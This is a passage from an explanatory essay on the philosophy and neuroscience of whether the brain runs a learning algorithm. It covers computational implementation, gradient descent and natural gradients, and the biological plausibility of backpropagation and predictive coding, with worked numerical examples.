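Chalmers found that this repair is not quite enough. If an object contains a clock that reliably goes through a sequence of states and a dial that stays where it is set, it satisfies the stricter definition for every automaton without inputs. He replies that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. The definition is harder to satisfy for automata with inputs, but a system that has a dial and records every input still satisfies it. For example, a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives would, if it had a dial and recorded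 its inputs, count as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Chalmers calls this result "quite counterintuitive".

His solution is to treat a state as a list of separate components, such as the slope and the intercept, in what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a distinct region of the system, and the regions affect one another as the algorithm requires. To fake this, a system would need every component to record the entire previous state of all the others. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about $5\times10^{47}$ times as long as at the start, which is more than any realistic system could hold.

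Chalmers admits that such fakes remain logically possible. He also admits that requiring distinct regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory. This second point matters for brains because a brain might run a learning algorithm and still fail his test if one of the algorithm's quantities is spread over many synapses that also hold other quantities.

Mark Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a finite period every open system goes through the states of a given run. Someone might use this against Chalmers by asking why it should matter what a system would have done in circumstances that never arose. The objection has some force about consciousness, since it can seem odd for a person's present experience to depend on inactive connections. It has much less force about learning, because a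 learning rule specifies how a system would change under different experiences, and there is no rule without those counterfactuals.

Putnam's mapping is also suspicious because someone has to work out the steps of the computation before the mapping can be made. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that a list of consecutive whole numbers would do as well as the rock, because the mapping only writes those steps beside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a related reply to Jack Copeland, who objects that these mappings are made after the fact, whereas we use a computer to get steps we don't already have.

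### Piccinini's account

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini adds a requirement about function. On his mechanistic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a heart do. One of the system's functions must be to process something according to rules that depend only on certain differences within that thing, not on what it is made of. Mercury doesn't compute because it has no function. A stomach has one, but it doesn't compute either, because digestion depends on particular chemicals.

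The appeal to function also allows for mistakes. If a calculator with a faulty chip gives 5 for 2 + 2, the causal account implies that it has correctly computed something other than addition. Piccinini can say that it failed to do what it is for, which is to add. Likewise, a damaged brain might run its usual learning algorithm badly rather than a new one perfectly.

In a 2013 paper, Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued that brains do compute, but that neural computation is neither digital nor analogue and is a kind of its own. Digital computers process strings of discrete symbols, while analogue computers process quantities that vary continuously. Neurons signal mostly with spikes, brief electrical pulses that either happen or do not, so a train of spikes is not a continuous signal. It is not a string of symbols either. The rate and timing of spikes usually matter most, and these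 vary by degrees. Nothing divides the train into separate places like those of the digits in a number.

The textbook definition of an algorithm may be too narrow for the brain. A rule under which synapses change smoothly over time looks more like a law of motion than a step-by-step procedure, so one could refuse to call it an algorithm. The choice of word matters less than whether the quantities in the rule exist in the brain as separate things and affect one another as they do in the rule.

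Philosophers have not agreed on what it means for a physical system to compute. Kersten (2026), reviewing Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, asks what separates a laptop and a human brain from a rock and a solar system. The obvious answer, that only the laptop and the brain compute, is harder to justify than one might expect. Anderson and Piccinini return to mappings between physical and computational states, but they strictly limit which mappings count.

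### Whether the brain is a computer

Neuroscientists have a related dispute about the word "computer". Brette defines a computer as something programmable, which includes analogue and quantum computers as well as laptops. He argues that brains are not literally programmable, because nobody gives them instructions and natural selection does not write programs to achieve a goal. He adds that a brain does not program itself when it learns, because its plasticity follows particular rules and cannot produce just any result, so a cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

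Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on links between neuroscience and AI, argued in 2022 that people disagree about whether the brain is a computer because they use the word "computer" in two ways. In computer science, they said, a computer is physical machinery that can in theory compute any function that some algorithm can compute. A person with unlimited time, pencils and paper could follow any program, so brains are literally computers by this definition. Outside computer science, people usually mean a manufactured device that works through its inputs in sequence, and brains are clearly nothing like that.

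Brette thinks the phrase "can in theory" hides the disagreement. Someone could wire a large enough pile of electronic components into a circuit for any computable function, but the pile becomes a computer only with machinery that builds the right circuit from instructions. His definition also matches neither of the two meanings, so Richards and Lillicrap have not shown that the whole dispute is verbal, though they are right that people often use the word "computer" differently. Settling the matter in their favour would still tell us little about learning, because a machine that can run any algorithm can run any learning algorithm, and we would need to find out which one it runs.

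In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), Brette extended his criticism to the idea of a parameter. In a model of a neural network, the modeller decides which quantities are parameters, which can be reset at will, and which are variables that change as the model runs. A brain has no such division, because synaptic strengths also change as part of the process. This is a good objection to calling synaptic strengths a program, but a weaker objection to the claim that the brain runs a learning algorithm. The line-fitter's slope and intercept also change by a fixed rule as it learns, without anyone resetting them.

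In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta takes a position in between. She rejects the literal claim that part of the visual system shares certain computational properties with an artificial network trained to classify images, and treats the likeness as an analogy that depends on the researcher's aims. Those aims do affect which quantities go into a model. But once a model predicts that silencing certain cells will stop a certain kind of learning, the result of the experiment does not depend on anyone's aims.

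In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that words such as "compute" and "computer" are technical terms that "bind us to stringent meanings", so anyone who says that the mind is a computer must reason about it as one. They object that many cognitive scientists reason about it as if it were a substance. When European alchemists tried to copy Chinese porcelain, they could judge a sample by properties such as whiteness and translucency. Computations are different because very different machinery can carry out the same one, and similar-looking machinery can carry out different ones. Similar activity in a brain and an artificial network is therefore weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it looks.

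Brette would drop much of the computational vocabulary, while Guest and her colleagues mainly ask people who use it to accept the consequences. They agree that "algorithm" should not be a fancy word for any quantitative description.

### Two learners with the same behaviour

The line-fitter can show how much behaviour leaves open. Call it the adjuster, since it adjusts its slope and intercept after each point. Now build a second learner, the storer, which has neither. For every point it sees, it makes a prediction and then files away the position $x_i$ and the error $e_i$. To predict at a new position $x$, it goes through all its records and computes

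$$\hat y = 0.1\sum_i e_i\,(x_i x + 1).$$

On the same three points as before, the storer's errors are 2, 4.4 and 2.12. At $x=4$ it therefore predicts $0.1(2\times5 + 4.4\times9 + 2.12\times13)$, or about 7.7, and so does the adjuster. If the adjuster starts from zero, its slope is always $0.1\sum e_i x_i$ and its intercept is always $0.1\sum e_i$, so $wx+b$ equals the storer's sum. The two learners therefore make the same predictions after any training, and no test of those predictions could tell them apart.

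This is a simple example of Putnam's second result. The storer keeps a record from which one could reconstruct every input, so with a dial added and numbers of limited precision, it runs the adjuster's algorithm by Chalmers's definition for automata without parts. Only a definition that takes the parts into account can rule this out, because no part of the storer holds the slope.

| Test | Storer | Adjuster |
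|---|---|---|
| Train on any new points and compare predictions | Same as the adjuster | Same as the storer |
| Count the stored numbers after 1,000 points | 2,000 | 2 |
| Compare a history of $(1,2)$ with a history of $(1,1)$ then $(1,1.2)$ | Different records | Same state, $w=b=0.2$ |
| Erase the record of the second point | Prediction at $x=4$ falls from 7.7 to 3.8, and at $x=0$ from 0.85 to 0.41 | No such record to erase |
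| Halve the quantity that holds the slope | No such quantity to halve | Prediction at $x=4$ falls from 7.7 to 4.3, and at $x=0$ it stays at 0.85 |
| Block all lasting change | Learning stops | Learning stops |

In the last row, a drug prevents synapses from changing and the animal stops learning. This is good evidence that learning needs those changes, but it is consistent with both kinds of learner, so it doesn't show which algorithm the changes carry out.

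Measurements alone can also mislead. An adjuster might keep records of every point it has seen but never use them to make predictions. Someone who found those records in its internal state would wrongly conclude that it was a storer. Erasing a record would reveal the mistake, because the predictions would stay the same. Response times are weaker evidence, because a storer slows down as its records accumulate if it searches them one at a time, but may not if it searches them all at once.

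Researchers often have much less evidence than this. Work that compares artificial networks with brains usually relies on correlations between a model's outputs or internal activity and human behaviour or brain scans. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) reconstruct the reasoning: if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do; this model correlates; so it does what humans do. They argue that the first premise is false, and that hardly anyone would defend it if asked. If a model does what humans do, it will fit the data, but the converse doesn't follow, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it rained.

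They also notice that researchers apply the premise selectively. Tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a network label an obvious panda as a gibbon. If researchers were seriously committed to the premise, such a failure should make them doubt either the premise or the correlation. Instead, they usually say the network needs modification.

Scientists could answer that they are weighing probabilities and not doing deductive logic, and Guest and Martin themselves do not recommend deductive rules for such problems. Even so, the strength of a match depends on the alternatives. If $D$ is the data and $X$ and $Y$ are two candidate algorithms, then

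$$\frac{P(X\mid D)}{P(Y\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid X)}{P(D\mid Y)}\times\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)}.$$

Predictions are equally probable under the storer and the adjuster, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and even a million matching predictions don't change the odds. Behaviour is more useful evidence when it would differ between the candidates, and a clear mismatch with what we observe can rule one out.

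### What "the brain runs learning algorithm X" needs

The adjuster's rule changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input. Someone who claims that part of an animal's brain runs this rule must first say what in the brain carries the weight, the error and the input. For example, the weight might be the strength of a synapse, the input the firing of one cell and the error the firing of another. They must fix these choices before looking at the data that will test them. If they can choose again after each experiment, they can make almost any rule fit, which is how Putnam made the rock fit.

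Next, the synapse has to change as the rule predicts over a wide range of experiences, including some that were not used to find the match. The most informative experiences are those for which rival rules predict different changes. For example, if an experimenter could hold the error signal at zero while the line-fitter received its third point, the adjuster's rule would predict no change, but a simple Hebbian rule, which does not use errors, would still predict one.

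That experiment shows whether the error signal causes the change. Another has to show that the change causes the improvement. If the experimenter reverses only the change in those synapses, the animal should lose what it learned, and in the way the rule predicts. Otherwise the synapses might only record learning that happens elsewhere.

No brain will follow such a rule exactly, because synapses are noisy and cells die. People can fairly claim that a brain follows one approximately, as long as they state how close the match has to be and rival rules don't match just as well. They should also state which level of detail they mean. One could build a storer out of synapses that files each record by adjusting thousands of connection strengths. It would store cases at one level and adjust weights at another. Chalmers accepts that one system can run several programs at once, and the philosopher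 Oron Shagrir argues that one system can implement quite different complex automata at the same time. So evidence that a brain runs X does not by itself show that it runs nothing else.

Few experiments can do all of this, since an animal's brain has too many synapses to track. Partial evidence can still support a family of algorithms, and usually does. If cells in some region fire in proportion to an animal's errors, that favours algorithms that use an error signal over those that don't, but it doesn't show whether or how the signal changes the synapses.

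## Whether all learning is gradient descent

Gradient descent is the algorithm that people most often say the brain uses or lacks. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that one can rewrite almost any learning rule that improves a system's performance as a form of gradient descent. But the theorem covers so many rules that we can learn very little about brains from it.

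### Steepest descent

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises if that parameter increases while the others stay put. For the line-fitter at $w=b=0$, where its errors on the three points are 2, 5 and 6, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -2\sum_i x_i e_i = -60, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -2\sum_i e_i = -26.$$

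Both are negative, so increasing either parameter lowers the loss, and $w$ has the larger effect. Gradient descent moves all the parameters, written together as $\theta$, in the opposite direction to the gradient:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 0.01$, the line-fitter moves to $w=0.6$, $b=0.26$ and its loss falls from 65 to about 29. With $\eta = 0.1$, it overshoots to $w=6$, $b=2.6$ and the loss rises to 349, because the slopes are only a good guide close to the starting point.

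The line-fitter uses stochastic gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that uses one point at a time. Its first step increased both parameters by 0.2. That direction is about 22 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent for all three points together.

The direction of steepest descent depends on the units of the parameters. If someone records the intercept in units a tenth of the size, each unit affects the loss a tenth as much. Gradient descent then moves the intercept by a tenth as many units, each a tenth as big, so the intercept changes a hundredth as much as before, although the data and the loss are the same. For a synapse, it isn't obvious whether the right quantity to measure is its strength, the logarithm of its strength or the number of receptors in it.

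Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998, makes this choice explicit. It measures the length of a change $a$ as $\sqrt{a^\top M a}$, where the matrix $M$, called a metric, is symmetric and positive definite. "Positive definite" means that every change except zero has a positive length. The steepest descent by this measure is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,M^{-1}\nabla L.$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is plain gradient descent. Amari had a principled choice of $M$ in mind, but the theorem holds for any metric, including one that changes over time.

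### The rewriting theorem

Let $y = -\nabla L$ be the direction of steepest descent in the ordinary sense, and let $g$ be the direction in which the learning rule actually moves the parameters. If the parameters change smoothly, the loss falls at the rate $y^\top g$. So it falls exactly when $y^\top g > 0$, which means that the angle between $y$ and $g$ is acute. The theorem is that whenever this holds, some metric satisfies $Mg = y$, and therefore $g = -M^{-1}\nabla L$. With $D$ parameters, one such metric is

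$$M = \frac{yy^\top}{y^\top g} + \sum_{i=1}^{D-1} u_i u_i^\top,$$

where the $u_i$ are independent directions perpendicular to $g$.

When $M$ multiplies $g$, all the $u_i$ terms vanish and the first term leaves $y$, as required. $M$ is also positive definite. For any nonzero $x$, $x^\top M x$ is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it could be zero only if $x$ were perpendicular to $y$ and to every $u_i$. No nonzero $x$ is, because only multiples of $g$ are perpendicular to every $u_i$, and $g$ is not perpendicular to $y$. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric that works has this form, and there are infinitely many.

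Here is a case with two parameters. Let $y = (1,0)$ and $g = (1,1)$. The second parameter makes no difference to the loss at this point, so plain gradient descent would leave it alone, but the rule changes it as much as the first. The angle between $y$ and $g$ is 45 degrees and $y^\top g = 1$. Taking $u = (1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $g$, gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

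Then $Mg = (2-1,\,-1+1) = (1,0) = y$. For any change $(p,q)$, the squared length is $2p^2 - 2pq + q^2 = p^2 + (p-q)^2$, which is positive unless $p$ and $q$ are both zero, so $M$ is a valid metric. The steps $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ reduce the loss equally fast, but under $M$ the first has length $\sqrt2$ and the second has length 1, so the second is the steeper way down.

The condition number of $M$ measures how much the metric has to distort distances. It is the largest squared length that $M$ gives to any step of ordinary length 1, divided by the smallest. For this $M$ it is about 6.9. Halving the second matrix in the sum gives another valid metric with a condition number of about 5.8, and no metric does better at 45 degrees. For an angle $\psi$, the best achievable value is

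$$\kappa = \frac{1+\sin\psi}{1-\sin\psi}.$$

This number measures how far a rule departs from plain gradient descent. It is 1 when the rule follows the gradient exactly, about 130 when the rule is 80 degrees away from the gradient, and about 13,000 at 89 degrees.

### Finite steps and setbacks

The theorem needs an extra condition when a learner moves in separate steps. If the loss is bowl-shaped everywhere, any step that lowers it will do. Otherwise, the proof requires the step size to satisfy

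$$\eta < \frac{1}{h}\,\frac{\lVert\bar y\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\cos\bar\psi,$$

where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards, $\bar y$ is a kind of average downhill slope over the step, and $\bar\psi$ is the angle between $\bar y$ and $g$.

The journal version, *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent* (2026), includes a counterexample for large steps. A learner with one parameter and the loss $L(\theta) = -\theta + 2\sin\theta$ jumps from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=2\pi$, and its loss falls from 0 to about $-6.3$. But at $\theta=0$ the loss rises as $\theta$ increases, so the learner has jumped over a hill. With one parameter, $M$ is a single number, and here it would have to be negative, which a metric can't be.

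A rule may also worsen performance on some steps, as long as it improves performance over some window of time. To cover this case, Shoji and colleagues replace the loss with its average over the coming window. They tried this on a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits by feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections. The loss rose and fell from step to step, but its average over 300 steps fell. However, the average depends on where the rule will take the system, so the rule now helps define the loss it is supposed to descend.

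### How little the theorem requires

In this sense, "the brain does gradient descent" means little more than "the brain's learning improves something". Wherever the loss has a slope, half of all possible directions lower it, and moving in any of them is natural gradient descent under some metric. A learner that tries small random changes and keeps those that help would count as doing gradient descent. The result also applies outside learning. As Shoji and colleagues acknowledge, mathematicians had already proved a version of it for any smoothly changing system in which some quantity steadily falls. A cooling cup of coffee, for example, does natural gradient descent on the square of the difference between its temperature and the room's.

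The theorem excludes systems that don't improve, so it is less empty than the argument that a rock runs every program. But people who deny that the brain does gradient descent rarely deny that the brain improves.

Blake Richards and Konrad Kording had already put the main idea informally in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients* (2023). If a system improves through small changes, those changes must correlate with the gradient. They argued that physiologists who asked how changes in synapses could be useful were therefore implicitly asking how the brain approximates gradients. This is a reasonable way to organise research on plasticity because it directs attention to whether a given change would help. But "approximates" suggests that the brain's changes are close to the gradient, and a small change can bring improvement even at an angle of 89 degrees to it.

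### Rules that follow no gradient

The claim that a brain does *plain* gradient descent is much stronger. Some rules are not plain gradient descent on any loss, however cleverly one chooses it. Imagine two brain regions with one parameter each, $a$ and $b$. The first region changes $a$ by gradient descent on $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$, which moves $a$ towards $b$. The second changes $b$ by gradient descent on $\tfrac12(a+b)^2$, which moves $b$ towards $-a$. Together they follow

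$$\dot a = -a + b, \qquad \dot b = -a - b,$$

where the dots mean rates of change. If the pair were descending a single loss, the effect of $b$ on $\dot a$ would have to equal the effect of $a$ on $\dot b$, because the order in which one takes the two slopes of a smooth loss makes no difference. Here the effects are $+1$ and $-1$, so there is no such loss.

Yet $a$ and $b$ spiral in towards zero, and $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ decreases throughout. Their direction of motion is always 45 degrees from this function's direction of steepest descent, and at $(-1,0)$ the numbers are the same as in the worked example. The theorem therefore applies to the pair, but the loss involved is not one that either region is descending.

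Real brains may well contain rules of this kind. Neurons are generally either excitatory or inhibitory, meaning that they make other neurons more or less active, and similar activity can strengthen one synapse while weakening another. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, studied what happens when some neurons in an artificial network follow gradient descent with the sign reversed. In the smallest case, the network has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose product should equal a target $s$:

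$$\dot w_1 = w_2(s - w_1w_2), \qquad \dot w_2 = -w_1(s - w_1w_2).$$

Under this rule, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ never changes. If the target is 1 and both weights start at 0.5, their product cannot exceed 0.25. The weights circle forever, and the error oscillates between 0.75 and 1.25.

Larger networks tolerated reversed rules better. In one with 1,010 parameters, reversing the rule for a single weight in the output layer made learning faster, and reversing the rules for up to half of the output weights still helped. Reversing rules in the previous layer, however, could make learning chaotic. These were still small networks learning to imitate other networks, so the result shows that such rules can work but doesn't show that brains benefit from them.

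Ninou and colleagues point out that the circling case does not meet the theorem's condition. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a learner that circles forever makes no lasting progress. The harder case is when the loss rises for a while and then falls. No metric works for the original loss during the rise, so one has to switch to the averaged loss. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the process should still be called "gradient descent" after that switch.

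A rule that follows no gradient can even be the best one available. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) treats learning as choosing a whole path through the space of parameters. The learner is penalized for having a high loss and for changing its parameters quickly, and later penalties count for less. If only the near future matters, the best rule is gradient descent. If the more distant future matters too, the best rule has momentum, meaning each step keeps some of the direction of the last. If something else also changes the parameters, as when synapses drift by themselves, the best rule may not be gradient descent on any loss.

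They suggest that some of the brain's plasticity rules could be efficient for this reason. The idea is plausible, but their framework is nearly as flexible as the theorem. If one sets the drift equal to the observed changes and makes the loss constant, any rule is optimal, because following the drift incurs no penalty. So their framework can explain a rule in the brain only if someone measures the drift independently.

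Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist who thinks the cortex uses a form of backpropagation, cites their paper as a general framework for gradient-based learning (*This is how the Neocortex Learns*, 2026). Their paper is such a framework, but it gives equal standing to rules that aren't gradient-based.

### Whether the brain has a loss function

All of this assumes that the brain has a loss. Candidates include failed predictions, missed rewards and, at a stretch, failure to survive and reproduce, but these can conflict. Aaron Batista, one of the Carnegie Mellon and Pittsburgh researchers who questioned the view of learning as optimisation, told Carnegie Mellon University that an artificial system "usually does just one thing and does it really well", whereas many processes go on in a brain at once.

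They also listed large changes in activity unrelated to the task. These are hard to explain by plain gradient descent on the task's loss, which does not change any parameter that has no effect on the loss. Natural gradient descent can explain them, since the rule in the worked example changed just such a parameter. The theorem is flexible enough to fit the finding, but that flexibility also means the finding is not evidence for the theorem.

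If the brain has several losses, their sum can fall without the brain doing gradient descent on it. In the example of the two regions, the sum $a^2+b^2$ falls, but gradient descent on it would give $\dot a = -2a$, with no dependence on $b$, and the first region doesn't follow that rule. We would predict the region's behaviour better by knowing its own loss. Losses for particular regions or kinds of cell may therefore be more useful than one for the whole brain.

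A loss function chosen after seeing the results explains nothing. Suppose we recorded all of a man's synapses for a year, during which he developed a ruinous gambling habit. We could define his loss at any moment as the distance between his synapses then and his synapses at the end of the year. That loss would fall to zero over the year, so by this measure he improved. Forgetting his French over the year would also count as improvement if we defined the loss the same way.

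To avoid this, researchers have to fix the loss first and then predict something they haven't yet looked at. A study described in MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* comes close. Researchers used gradient descent to train artificial networks on the same object categories that monkeys had learned to recognise. Parts of these networks corresponded to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Only some networks learned in a way that matched the monkeys' behaviour, and in those, the changes in the corresponding part resembled the changes in the monkeys' brains.

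*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* uses gradient descent to work out how a system should change to do a task well. Its loss came from the task, not from the neural changes it was meant to explain. But the paper does not claim that the monkeys' synapses follow gradient descent, and a different rule could lead to similar changes.

### What experiments could show

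Once the loss is fixed, the metric becomes a question for experiments. Plain gradient descent can push a synapse's strength through zero, turning an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one, which real neurons generally don't allow. A talk at CNS 2026, a computational neuroscience meeting, proposed a rule called exponentiated gradient instead. It multiplies each strength by a factor:

$$w \leftarrow w\,e^{-\eta\,\partial L/\partial w}.$$

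For small steps, exponentiated gradient is natural gradient descent with a metric that makes a given change count for more in a weak synapse than in a strong one. Suppose two synapses have strengths 0.05 and 2, and $\eta\,\partial L/\partial w$ is 0.1 for both. Plain gradient descent would change them to $-0.05$ and 1.9, and exponentiated gradient to about 0.045 and 1.81. Because exponentiated gradient multiplies strengths, it also leads to a log-normal distribution, with many weak synapses and a few very strong ones, as experimenters find in brains. This is evidence about the metric, but other processes could produce the same distribution.

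A small step at an angle $\psi$ reduces the loss by $\cos\psi$ times as much as a step of the same length straight down the gradient. At 45 degrees that is 71%. With a million parameters, a random change that happens to help is typically about 0.06 degrees short of a right angle, so it reduces the loss by about a thousandth as much as a step down the gradient. A learner that relied on such changes would still satisfy the theorem but, unlike one that moved at 45 degrees, would be too slow to learn anything complicated in a lifetime.

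Measuring the angle in an animal is very hard because it requires knowing how each synapse affects performance. The neuroscientist Valerio Francioni explained the problem in MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, using the example of someone learning the piano. He could record their brain and find activity that changed as they improved, but he couldn't make them a better pianist by manipulating that activity, because nobody knows how individual neurons contribute to the playing.

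The theorem doesn't imply that any neuron carries information about the gradient, just as water runs downhill without containing a record of the slope. The title of MIT's article makes the more specific claim that neurons receive individually tailored teaching signals. A learner relying on random changes would not need such signals.

Gradient information could also be present without any neurons devoted to it. O'Reilly thinks it lies in how activity changes between the cortex's prediction and the outcome, which arrives a fraction of a second later. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested part of this idea by stimulating pairs of connected neurons in brain tissue outside the animal. Connections strengthened when the firing rate doubled halfway through a fifth of a second of stimulation, weakened when it halved, and showed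 no net change when it stayed constant, even at the higher rate. A simple Hebbian rule predicts strengthening at a constant high rate, so the result counts against it. But the experimenters set the firing rates, so they did not test whether a rise in firing reflects an error when an animal is learning.

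## Backpropagation and the cortex

Gradient descent requires a gradient but doesn't specify how to compute it. An engineer could find it by changing one weight slightly, rerunning the network to see how much the loss changes, and repeating this for every other weight. With a million weights, that would take a million extra runs for every step. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass forwards through the network and one pass backwards, which makes it practical to train large networks. To deny that the brain uses backpropagation is therefore to make a claim about how changes to synapses are determined, and a brain without backpropagation could still follow the gradient closely.

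### A chain of two weights

Backpropagation matters only when a weight affects the output through other weights. In the smallest example, an input $x$ passes through a weight $w_1$ to a hidden unit $h$ (one that is neither an input nor an output), and then through $w_2$ to the output $y$:

$$h = w_1x, \qquad y = w_2h, \qquad L = \tfrac12(t-y)^2.$$

Here $t$ is the target. Let $x=1$, $w_1=0.5$, $w_2=2$ and $t=2$. The forward pass gives $h=0.5$ and $y=1$, so the output is 1 too low and the loss is 0.5. The backward pass starts at the output:

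1. The output is 1 too low, so the slope of the loss with respect to $y$ is $-1$.
2. $w_2$ affects $y$ in proportion to $h$, so its slope is $-1\times0.5=-0.5$.
3. $h$ affects $y$ in proportion to $w_2$, so its slope is $-1\times2=-2$.
4. $w_1$ affects $h$ in proportion to $x$, so its slope is $-2\times1=-2$.

In a deeper network, each layer would reuse the slopes already found for the layer above it, which is why the method needs little computation. A step of 0.1 changes $w_1$ to 0.7 and $w_2$ to 2.05. The output rises to 1.435 and the loss falls to about 0.16.

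The change in $w_2$ depends on the output error and on $h$, which are both available at the ends of that connection. The change in $w_1$ also depends on $w_2$, the strength of a different connection. In a brain, a synapse onto the hidden cell would have to change according to the strength of one of that cell's output synapses. Neuroscientists know of no way for information about one synapse's strength to reach the other, and they call this the weight transport problem. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, normally conduct in one direction, so the error would have to return along other fibres, with synapses that match the forward ones in strength.

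An exact match looks impossible where an excitatory cell and an inhibitory cell connect to each other, because the two connections have opposite signs.

### Sending the error back through the wrong weight

Suppose the error returns through a separate connection of fixed strength $b$, independent of $w_2$. The rule for $w_2$ stays the same, but the change in $w_1$ now uses $b$ in place of $w_2$.

| Backward weight $b$ | New $w_1$ | New output | Loss after one step |
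|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (backpropagation) | 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| −0.7 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

With 0.7, $w_1$ moves in the right direction but not as far. With $-0.7$, it moves the wrong way and the loss rises.

But if the chain keeps learning with a backward weight of $-0.7$, it recovers. The loss rises to about 6.7 by the eleventh step, and by then $w_1$ is negative. That makes $h$ negative, so the learning rule now lowers $w_2$. After 19 steps, $w_1$ is about $-2.18$, $w_2$ is about $-0.87$, and the loss is about 0.005. The forward weight now has the same sign as the backward one, so the error signal has the correct sign. This is the effect behind feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and others demonstrated in larger networks in 2016.

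Feedback alignment does not scale well. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that it and several related methods did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A better remedy is to let the backward weights learn. John Kolen and Jordan Pollack noticed in 1994 that if a forward and a backward weight always receive the same change, and both also decay a little at each step, the gap between them shrinks. If $b$ starts at 0.7 and $w_2$ at 2, a decay of 10% per step shrinks the gap from 1.3 to about 0.45 in ten steps, whatever changes the two weights have received. In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet with this method.

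So weight transport is no longer a good reason to think the brain can't use backpropagation, though it does mean we should ask for evidence of backward synapses that learn in the required way.

### The other objections

Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, made the best-known case against backpropagation in the brain in 1989. He argued that, taken literally, it would need information to travel rapidly backwards along axons, which seemed very unlikely. O'Reilly traces to Crick's article a "widespread and persistent belief" that backpropagation is incompatible with biology. Besides weight transport, critics usually raise these difficulties:

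- **Separate phases.** In the chain, the backward pass leaves $h$ at 0.5 while it works out the slopes. Feedback in the cortex generally changes the activity of the cells it reaches. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, contrast the repeated passes and synchronised updates of backpropagation with the local, continuous interactions from which they think brains learn.
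- **Stored activity.** The update of $w_2$ uses the value that $h$ had during the forward pass. If the error arrives a tenth of a second later, the cell may already be responding to something else.
- **Signed errors.** The output can be too high or too low, but a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. It could signal a negative error by firing below its usual rate, but many cortical neurons fire so slowly that they have little room to do this.
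- **The target.** In the example, someone supplied the 2. A brain has to get its targets from somewhere, and the usual suggestion is that it predicts what will happen next and then finds out.

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues answered these objections in 2020 by dropping the idea that the brain sends errors backwards. They suggested that feedback nudges the activity of lower cells towards values that would have given a better result, and that a synapse can learn from the resulting change in activity. The influence of feedback on activity, which had been an objection, would then be part of the mechanism. They had no direct evidence that synapses learn this way, and mainly argued that the possibility should be taken seriously. Most current proposals are variations on their idea.

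### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, cells at each stage predict the activity at the next, and separate error cells signal the mismatch. The two-weight chain shows how this can do the work of backpropagation:

1. Hold the input at 1 and the output at its target, 2.
2. Let $h$ start at 0.5, the value predicted from the input. The hidden error, $h-w_1x$, is 0, and the output error, $t-w_2h$, is 1.
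3. Let $h$ move until the sum of the two squared errors is as small as possible. At first, the output error pushes $h$ up with a strength of $2\times1=2$, the same size as the slope that backpropagation computes. The push weakens as $h$ rises, and $h$ settles at 0.9, with a hidden error of 0.4 and an output error of 0.2.
4. Change each weight by 0.1 times the error at its far end times the activity at its near end. So $w_1$ grows by $0.1\times0.4\times1=0.04$ and $w_2$ by $0.1\times0.2\times0.9=0.018$.

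With the output released, the chain now gives about 1.09, with a loss of 0.41. The weights changed less than under backpropagation because $h$ had already absorbed most of the error. The ratio of their changes was also about 2.2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that the weight changes approach those of backpropagation under certain conditions. In the chain, this happens as the pull from the output gets weaker.

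Each weight change now depends only on what is present at the two ends of the connection, and no mechanism has to keep $h$ constant. Pairs of error cells, one for "too high" and one for "too low", could handle signed errors. But the push in step 3 has a strength of 2 because $w_2$ is 2, so the connection from the error cell back to the hidden cell must match $w_2$. The same product of activities can govern both connections, so Kolen and Pollack's remedy can be used here.

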